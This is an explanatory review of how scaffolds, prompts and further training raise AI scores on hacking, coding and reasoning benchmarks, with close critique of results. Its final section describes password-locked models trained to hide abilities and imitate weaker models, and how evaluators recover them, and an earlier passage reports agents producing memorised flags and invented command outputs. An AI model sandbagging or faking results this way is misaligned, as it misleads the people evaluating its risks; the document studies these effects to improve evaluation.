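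The announced improvement on memory corruption was larger, from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.24 was the best earlier score of any model, while GPT-4 Turbo's own earlier score was 0.16. The test that produced the 0.76 included problems with an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55 when the researchers removed that solution.

Smaller models gained less from Naptime. On buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to combine all the tools. But the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when they added a sentence telling it that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its low score may not reflect its ability either.

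### How solid is Palisade's result?

The claim that Palisade's agent beat earlier work, scoring 95% against 29%, 40% and 72%, compares results that differ in several ways. Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4 are different models from GPT-4o, so the difference between their scores and 95% isn't the elicitation gap of any one model. The teams also used different sets of exercises.

Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could read images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. If all 15 count as failures, Palisade's agent solved 81 of 100. EnIGMA's 72 successes may include some of the 15, so EnIGMA solved between 57 and 72 of the other 85. Palisade's agent solved 81 of those 85, which is 9 to 24 more.

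It isn't obvious which exercises a fair test should leave out. DeepMind counted 81, although its exclusions, as Turtayev and colleagues list them, would leave only 78. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) repaired some of the set-ups and could use 91, so some of the 15 may have been solvable after minor repairs.

Palisade's agent also had five attempts at each exercise. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA among the evaluations that did not use repeated attempts. This difference weakens the argument that a plain agent works better than EnIGMA's elaborate one. It doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o's results with different scaffolds, because the basic scaffold had more attempts.

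Memorisation is a more serious worry, because picoCTF is a public competition and GPT-4o may have seen the exercises or their solutions in training. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo produced flags from unrelated exercises when it was stuck. In another case, an agent used the web address from a different exercise.

The team therefore asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the team saw as a sign that the exercises were easy. Two of the seven are the same exercise, included twice in the benchmark.

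Dropping all nine leaves 76 exercises, of which GPT-4o would have solved at most 26 with the basic scaffold in one attempt and at least 70 with the better one. The nine flags alone therefore can't explain the gain. Memorisation may have had other effects, though, because a model can remember the method from a published solution without remembering the flag. Memorised methods would probably help with both scaffolds, but a better scaffold might make more use of them.

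*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) presents software meant to settle such cases from the log of each attempt. The software finds where the flag first appears and checks whether the agent's actions account for it, which separates real solutions from flags that the agent recalled, looked up or guessed. *EnIGMA* had already described a related fault, in which a model makes up a command's output and continues as if it were real.

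Palisade's team also improved the agent while looking at its failures on the same exercises that produced the final score. They chose the packages, the number of turns and the timing of the plan this way, and set no exercises aside for a final test. The score is still informative about what GPT-4o can do on these 85 exercises, since the agent did find the flags. It is weaker evidence about new exercises of the same difficulty, and so about the team's broader claim that models have surpassed high-school level in hacking. However, most of the changes were general. The packages look most closely fitted to these exercises, and the agent solved only three fewer without them.

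### What a small budget buys

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, dealt with part of this problem by splitting the benchmark. They removed 10 exercises they considered unsolvable, used 54 for development and kept 36 for the final test. They tested how much they could raise the score of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, using a small, fixed amount of computing and no outside help.

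The budget was eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or the equivalent, which cost less than $36. The starting score, the average for one attempt, was 0.58. The best improvement raised it by more than 40%, to above about 0.81, or from roughly 21 of the 36 exercises to 29.

The higher figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so part of the gain comes from trying again. Wei and colleagues also chose the best result within the budget after seeing the scores on the 36 exercises, so it is slightly higher than it would be on new ones. Each exercise is worth almost three percentage points. The exact gain is therefore uncertain, but the price would be low even for a much smaller gain.

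Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning on several open-weight models. They gave each model one attempt, of up to 40 turns, at each of their 91 exercises. Fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score from 68.1% to 71.4%, and that of Qwen3 of the same size from 65.9% to 82.4%. Even before fine-tuning, both scored higher than the 62% GPT-4 had reached with ten attempts and the 2023 scaffold, though on a slightly different set of exercises.

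In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering scored zero before fine-tuning and 46.2% after. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size started at 34.1%, so the first model probably scored zero because it couldn't work with the scaffold, much like the models that Yang and colleagues had to leave out in 2023.

### Where hacking benchmarks stand now

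InterCode-CTF scores no longer reveal much about the strongest models. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues called the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) dropped high-school exercises from its results because they were too easy to be informative about risk. Researchers still use InterCode-CTF to test small models that run on ordinary computers, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

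Testers turned to harder exercises for stronger models. *Cybench* (2024) has 40, taken from four competitions, some of which closely simulate professional hacking. Models that score high on InterCode-CTF don't necessarily score high on *Cybench*. The fine-tuning that brought Qwen3 to 82.4% on InterCode-CTF's school-level exercises raised the number it solved on *Cybench* from 2 to 7, or 17.5%.

Scaffolds and budgets still affect scores on the harder sets. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews results from InterCode-CTF, *Cybench* and a university-level benchmark, finds that agent scaffolds raise scores in every category. The gains are largest in exercises on websites and smallest in cryptography that needs new mathematics. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on *Cybench* rises steadily with the money spent on each exercise.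 Testers now also use simulated networks and real software.

Records of how models solved old benchmarks may still hold some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used InterCode-CTF and *Cybench* for cybersecurity, along with benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. The researchers took problems that the three best earlier models had all solved and collected only the newer models' correct solutions. A language model compared these with the earlier models' solutions, two at a time, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well the newer models would do on harder problems.

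The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In cybersecurity, the error rose about fourfold when the researchers hid the models' commands and the outputs, so how an agent used its tools provided much of the useful information. The method isn't dependable yet, as judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked in ways the judges' reference solutions didn't cover. But the method needs only saved records, so in principle researchers could apply it to models that developers have since shut down.

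## Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different coding agents

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, solved about 33% of the problems in a software benchmark with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report both numbers in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

Nobody can split the 62.2% between the model and the scaffold, because the scaffold solves nothing on its own and the model can't open a file without one. But researchers can change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, measure how much the score changes, and compare that with the effect of changing the model.

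### SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people have checked. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users file "issues" that describe a bug or ask for a change. An agent gets the text of an issue and a copy of the project's code, then edits the code. The problem counts as solved if the edited code passes a set of automated tests.

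The agent doesn't see these tests while it works, so unlike an agent looking for a flag, it can't keep trying until it is right. If it produces five possible fixes, it has to choose which one to submit. It can write a test that reproduces the bug and discard any fix that fails that test, so writing tests and making repeated attempts work well together.

### What the better scaffolds added

Pimpale and colleagues gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For each problem, it could exchange at most 50 messages and use at most 2 million tokens. When the conversation grew too long, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages.

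The best public scaffolds usually gave models more tools or more computing time. Many were also tailored to the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The simple scaffold used a single prompt that told the model to find the bug, fix it, write a test and run the tests. The stronger scaffolds therefore seem to have gained from handling these steps separately and repeating them, though the paper doesn't break down the 29 points.

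Newer models raised the score slightly less than the better scaffold did. In the simple scaffold, Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024) scored 8.2%, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, and the October version scored 33.1%, a gain of about 25 points in eight months. OpenAI's o1, from December, scored 34.2%, so in this scaffold it looked about as good as the October Claude.

The 62.2% is the best of many public entries, and their developers, like Palisade's team, could tune their scaffolds on the test problems themselves.

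SWE-agent, an earlier example from 2024, gave GPT-4 commands designed for a language model to view, search and edit files. GPT-4 solved more issues with these commands than with an ordinary command line. According to *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of hacking agents, SWE-agent showed that on complex technical tasks, the design of this interface often matters more than the model's raw ability.

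### Low and high elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict how well agents would do in early 2026. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The forecast has two steps:

rating = *a* × release date + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* × rating + *d*)))

The first is a straight line through the best models at each date, and the second is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as the rating rises. When the researchers fitted the method to earlier models on older question-and-answer benchmarks and used it to predict later ones, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

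They then fitted the second step twice. The "low-elicitation" version used only the results of 17 models in their simple scaffold. The "high-elicitation" version added scores from public leaderboards. For January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast was 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the high-elicitation forecast was 87%. The high-elicitation forecast reached 90% around March 2026 and the low-elicitation forecast in January 2028, so the choice of scaffold data moved that date by almost two years.

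Every model on the low line had the same tools and limits, which makes their scores easier to compare. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because one scaffold may suit some models better than others. Qwen2.5-Coder, though made for programming, scored zero, probably because it had trouble operating the scaffold, while a larger general-purpose Qwen2.5 model scored 12.4%. The low line also predicts how models will do in a scaffold that nobody optimised, which is well below what a determined user could get.

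The high line is closer to what people could do, but almost every leaderboard point comes from a different scaffold. If developers build their best scaffolds for the newest models, the line mixes progress in scaffolds with progress in models. It also isn't an upper limit, because the fit includes results from the simple scaffold. Neither line accounts for models that use much more computing time per problem.

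On *Cybench*, the set of professional-level hacking exercises, the two forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far fewer people had tried to raise scores on it. A small difference between the forecasts can therefore mean that nobody has looked hard for a better scaffold.

The SWE-bench maintainers also use a uniform scaffold for one of their leaderboards. They ran the current models in their own small agent, so the results don't depend on the scores that developers report for themselves (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). This approach has the same strength and weakness as the low line.

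### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, as it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the remaining problems were too hard or faulty. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. It also warned that models had trained on the problems and their solutions.

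Multiplying the two percentages gives about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests always reject a correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 100% for their curve, so an agent that hadn't seen the answers may not have been able to reach the 87% they forecast.

These faults affect the comparison of scaffolds less, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced much the same tests in both, and 62.2% is well below 84%. Training on the solutions could still have affected the gap, as with the public hacking exercises.

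OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" and mentions a major upgrade to Epoch AI's scaffold in February 2026. A model scored before that upgrade must be rerun before its score can be compared with later ones.

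### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in each of three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. He published his predictions before collecting the data.

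One scaffold was ReAct, the loop of thoughts and actions that Palisade also used. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one copy of the model lists the next steps, a second carries them out, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without any tools, and a fresh copy then follows it.

A software fault on Anthropic's side interrupted 314 runs, all with Claude models. The table excludes those runs and shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. The gap is the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, shown with its 95% interval.

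| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 (17–36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 (13–33) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 (21–36) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 (10–24) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 (2–13) |

When comparing leading models, the scaffold can matter more than the model. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 by about 21 points with ReAct but trails it by 6 with Planner-Actor-Rater. Across all five models, the spread within one scaffold is 33 to 62 points, more than any model gains from a change of scaffold, but much of that spread comes from Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study. Among Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, the spread is 21 points with ReAct, 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 4 with planner-then-executor.

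Opus's 28-point gap shrinks to 14 if the interrupted runs count as wrong answers, and the true figure probably lies between the two. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool the other scaffolds had, and it lacked a text editor. The gap may therefore be due more to the tools than to the benefit of a planner or a rater.

The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, so differences in their scores are easier to attribute to the scaffolds themselves. Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. For Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5, the difference could easily be due to chance.

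The 6-point gap between GPT-5.5's highest and lowest scores is also weak evidence, even though its interval stays above zero. Such a gap can't be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive. No two of GPT-5.5's three scaffolds have clearly different scores.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, the gaps between scaffolds fell as expected on the easier questions, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones. Opus scored over 80% on the easier questions with every scaffold, so it had little room to improve there. Starace also ran all the models with reasoning off to control costs, and the gaps could be different with it on.

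### The same GPT-5 in three coding agents

*Baselines Before Architecture* compared scaffolds that people use for programming by running GPT-5 in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), OpenCode and Pi on 104 security tasks. Each task is a small website with a deliberate weakness and a hidden flag. Every run used a new random flag, so a model couldn't reproduce one from its training data. Each agent could spend up to $0.75 per task and went through the whole set twice.

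| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Across two passes, Codex solved an average of 67% of the tasks, OpenCode 53% and Pi 50%. Codex's lead in the first pass was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.015 against OpenCode and 0.023 against Pi), and it grew in the second. But results on individual tasks were unstable. Although Codex solved 70 tasks in each pass, it solved 22 tasks in only one of the two.

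Codex also cost more than twice as much to run, because the other agents stopped earlier on many tasks they failed. Two passes with OpenCode cost $23.86 and solved 67 tasks at least once, while a single pass with Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70. Most of the difference disappears at similar spending, so much of Codex's advantage seems to come from letting the model keep working.

Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the agent. In Codex, the average rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, a range of 25 points, compared with 17 between the three agents. The newer models had higher spending limits, but this doesn't explain the whole gain, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each.

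The researchers also compared plain Codex with scaffolds that other teams had designed for hacking. MAPTA, which splits the work among several roles, scored 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points more than Codex. PentestGPT V2, which adds memory and a search over possible attacks, scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, a lead of 5.2 points. Codex closes both gaps if a task counts as solved when either of two passes succeeds. The scores for the specialised systems come from their own papers, which used different set-ups and budgets.

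Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt made the results worse. Codex solved 64 and 58 tasks in its two passes with one version and 60 and 68 with the other, at a higher cost than with the default prompt.

This study made only two passes, too few for precise estimates, and about 40 of the websites needed repairs before they would run. All the models came from OpenAI, which may have favoured OpenAI's own agent.

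### Do commercial scaffolds still matter?

Some researchers doubt that elaborate scaffolds add much to newer models. Developers now train models to use tools, check their work and recover from errors over long tasks, and a scaffold that forces a model to do these things helps less if the model already does them. Step-by-step prompts similarly became less useful once developers trained models to reason.

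The most direct evidence is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measured it for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both in its own default scaffolds and in their developers' commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Neither commercial agent did better than METR's scaffolds, which are plain ReAct and Triframe, a scaffold that gets a strategy from an advisor before every action.

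The critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse. METR replied that it has tested both agents, as well as earlier published scaffolds, but conceded that the margins of error on time horizons are large, so its test could miss a modest benefit. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that, in a wider set of agent benchmarks, the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

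The controlled studies support part of the objection. Specialised hacking scaffolds added only 5 to 10 points to models that could already work as agents, and GPT-5.5's GAIA scores showed no clear difference between scaffolds. Those effects are far smaller than the 29-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5 scored 17 points lower in Pi than in Codex, and Gemini scored 11 points higher on GAIA with a different scaffold that had the same tools.

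These results are consistent if a competent simple scaffold now gets most of what a trained model can do, while a poor one still misses much of it. METR had worked on its default scaffolds before comparing them with commercial ones. According to Starace, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning them for two models in earlier work. By contrast, the ReAct scaffold on GAIA was an unmodified default. METR's result is therefore a good reason to expect little from replacing a well-tuned scaffold with a commercial product, but it doesn't mean that any scaffold is good enough.

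The type of task probably matters too. Programming is commercially valuable and easy to check automatically, so developers have good reason to train models for it. METR's tasks are mostly programming tasks, whereas GAIA also requires browsing the web and reading documents.

### Reading an older model's published score

An older model's published score usually comes from a scaffold built around the time of its release. Comparing that score with a new model's score in a newer scaffold can exaggerate the difference between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified is about 48 points below the 80.9% that the best agents had reached by early 2026, but its score of 62.2% in the best 2024 scaffold is only about 19 points below. Even that gap may be too large, since a current scaffold may work better with the model than the best one from 2024.

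Rerunning the older model in a current scaffold is better, but one new scaffold may not be enough. Designers test scaffolds on current models, and a weaker model may perform poorly in them. On GAIA's easier questions, planner-then-executor worked at least as well as ReAct for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, but it cut Haiku's score from 46% to 23%. Testing only the newer scaffold would have underestimated Haiku. A fair test of an older model therefore needs several scaffolds, including a simple one, and should report the best result and its cost.

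## Older open-weight models given further training

Further training changes a model's parameters, unlike a new prompt or scaffold, so only the developer, its fine-tuning customers and holders of the weights can apply it. It can also be unclear whether the improved model already had the ability or learned it during the extra training, a question that mostly doesn't arise with prompting.

### A thousand worked solutions

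In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released four months earlier. They looked for the simplest way to turn it into a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1.

The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then cut the collection to 1,000, favouring hard questions from many fields and dropping most of those that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or a smaller Qwen model could already answer. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of Gemini's answers to the final 1,000 correct, but the team kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

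Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At the rate Wei and colleagues paid for their hacking experiments, this would cost roughly $30, excluding the cost of the trial runs and of generating and selecting the solutions.

The team also controlled how long the new model, s1, reasons. The model normally produces a marker when it has finished reasoning. Software can suppress the marker and add the word "Wait", and the model then continues. In one example, s1 first counted two r's in "raspberry", then rechecked the word after the added "Wait" and found three.

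The table gives the scores in percent. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students and has 30 problems a year. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with added "Wait" | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

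Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. That is a relative figure, and on AIME 2024 s1 leads by 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems out of 30. On the science questions, o1-preview is 14 points ahead. The row with the added "Wait" slightly overstates s1's performance because no single setting produced all of its scores. The best AIME score came from adding the word four times, and the best MATH500 score came from adding it twice.

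The AIME 2024 problems were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its training data may have included them. On the 2025 exam, s1 scored 26.7% without the added word and 36.7% with it. Most of the other models in the comparison also did worse on that exam, so it may have been harder. Muennighoff and colleagues give no 2025 score for the original Qwen model, so the size of the gain on new problems is unknown.

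A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, which was trained on the same 1,000 questions with the same procedure, but with worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a newer open-weight reasoning model. The 2025 score without the added word rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Solutions from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's. The choice of teacher mattered a lot, and people could get better performance from Qwen2.5 because another developer had released a better model to copy from.

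The choice of questions also mattered. Training on a thousand questions picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, still ten points above the original model. Using all 59,000 gave 53.3%, barely different from the result with the selected thousand, but took 394 chip-hours instead of seven.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning on worked solutions requires a person or a model to write them, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to check answers. The model tries a problem many times, software marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. Developers used this method to build the leading reasoning models, and researchers have since applied it to many open-weight models.

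In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave models from before and after the training up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If training creates an ability, the trained version should still solve more problems than the original, however many attempts the original gets.

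To estimate success within *k* attempts, they drew *n* answers per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH dataset and tested on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved as training went on.

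| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the share of new problems that the model solved in one attempt. But with 256 attempts, the original model solved about five percentage points more than the most heavily trained version. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in other model families, in programming, and in problems that included pictures. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

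They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. They say this is because training can only reward answers the model tries. Out of the huge number of possible texts, it nearly always tries ones close to what it would have written anyway, and the rare exceptions are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

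The narrowing is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The same experiment compared models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of the six did slightly better than the original model on the new problems, and all six did slightly better on MATH500. The differences are about a point or less, so it seems that short training left the range about the same and long training reduced it.

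Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, after they removed the easily guessed problems, there were seven that the original model answered correctly only rarely. They set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The curves also cross in programming, where code that passes a set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

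The paper also lists which problems each version solved. On AIME 2024, the original solved 23 of 30 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of those. The original therefore solved nearly all the problems that the trained version did, and the one exception is hardly a new ability.

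*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply, argues instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, usually a sequence from easier to harder problems, can take a model beyond what the original model can do. This is plausible because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from, but practice on easier ones may raise its chances enough for a first success. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment might change the result.

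The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in these experiments were fairly new. Alibaba and Meta had released them well under a year before researchers trained them further. The GPT-J model behind Toolformer was older, at about 20 months, but its further training was ordinary fine-tuning. These experiments therefore don't establish how much current reinforcement learning would improve a model from 2023.

### Elicitation or creation

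Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which fine-tunes one model on solutions written by another, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek R1 outperformed the original at every number of attempts they tried. The s1 model was also distilled, with Gemini as the teacher, but Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning "just activates" an ability that Qwen2.5 had learned from the enormous amount of reasoning in its original training data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim more firmly, describing the reasoning ability as latent in the pretrained weights.

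Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to clarify what such a dispute is about. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in principle it could produce almost any solution. They therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, within a limited budget for sampling and search, and call this its accessible support. They define elicitation as training that makes behaviour within the accessible support more likely, and creation as training that extends that support. Evaluators mostly use "elicitation" more loosely, for any further training that raises a model's score.

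The argument rests on a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best distribution of answers under that penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. With *β* = 0.5, the correct answer rises to about 7%. With *β* = 0.2 it rises to 60%, and with *β* = 0.1 to more than 99%. A score can therefore jump from almost nothing to almost perfect although the model's original answers already included the right one. But if the old probability is zero, no reward can raise it, and if it is one in a billion, training will almost certainly never come across the answer.

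Li and Liu think that many large gains on benchmarks are of this sort, and that sampling the original model many more times would show whether they are. This test works poorly for some tasks because they need a long chain of unlikely steps, all of which must be kept until the end. For these tasks, training has to be combined with something that changes how the model reaches an answer, such as a search that keeps partial solutions, feedback on single steps, or tools. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities this way, but they credit the whole system rather than the reward alone. They take a similar view of supervised fine-tuning, which is limited only by the solutions it copies.

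Li and Liu's paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and they say there is no unique way to measure accessible support. The line between creating an ability and eliciting one also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If training makes a model solve a problem it used to solve once in 500 attempts, that counts as creation when the budget is ten attempts and as elicitation when it is a thousand.

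Under this definition, the case of s1 is mixed. Seven chip-hours and 1,000 examples, about half of them wrong, seem too little to teach a model much mathematics. In one attempt, s1 solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, solved 23 when given many attempts. Even allowing for some lucky guesses, the larger Qwen model that s1 was trained from could probably also solve most of the problems s1 solved.

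On the other hand, the solutions came from a stronger model, and switching to R1, a better teacher, nearly doubled the score on the 2025 exam. This suggests that fine-tuning did more than bring out an ability the model already had, though R1's solutions may just have been better at bringing it out. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the original model up to 64 times per problem, and it didn't catch up with s1. But they took a majority vote among the answers, which fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Counting the problems that the original model solved at least once would be a much better test of Li and Liu's distinction. This would work for AIME with some checking of the reasoning, but not for multiple-choice questions like GPQA's, where ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

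Whether further training revealed an ability or created it matters for explaining how the model works, but mostly doesn't matter for assessing risk. If $30 of training takes an open-weight model past a danger threshold, the model has passed that threshold in either case.

The distinction still helps a little with predicting who can do it and when. If Yue and colleagues are right, a tester could sample a model a few hundred times per task to roughly estimate what ordinary reinforcement learning would make reliable. That estimate would miss whatever the model might learn from expert data or a stronger teacher. Learning from a stronger teacher requires access to one, and better teachers keep appearing after a model's release.

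### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, the model may lack the ability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ruled that out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability they knew the models had. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. They then tried to recover that ability without the password.

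Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of reasoning. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, examples from one helped with the other, even when the two had different passwords.

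Poor solutions, written by the weaker model Llama 7B, worked less well. Locked models trained on them ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test. On a task where models had to explain errors in code, even training on good reference answers failed to restore the full score.

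Reinforcement learning needed no examples, but it needed some early successes. It recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked models were imitating a one-billion-parameter model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there was little to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Yue and colleagues describe the same limit, but here the ability was certainly present, so a failure of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

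In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods, using both ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which are harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes circuit-breaking as extra training that makes both the model's internal activity and its output differ when the password is missing.

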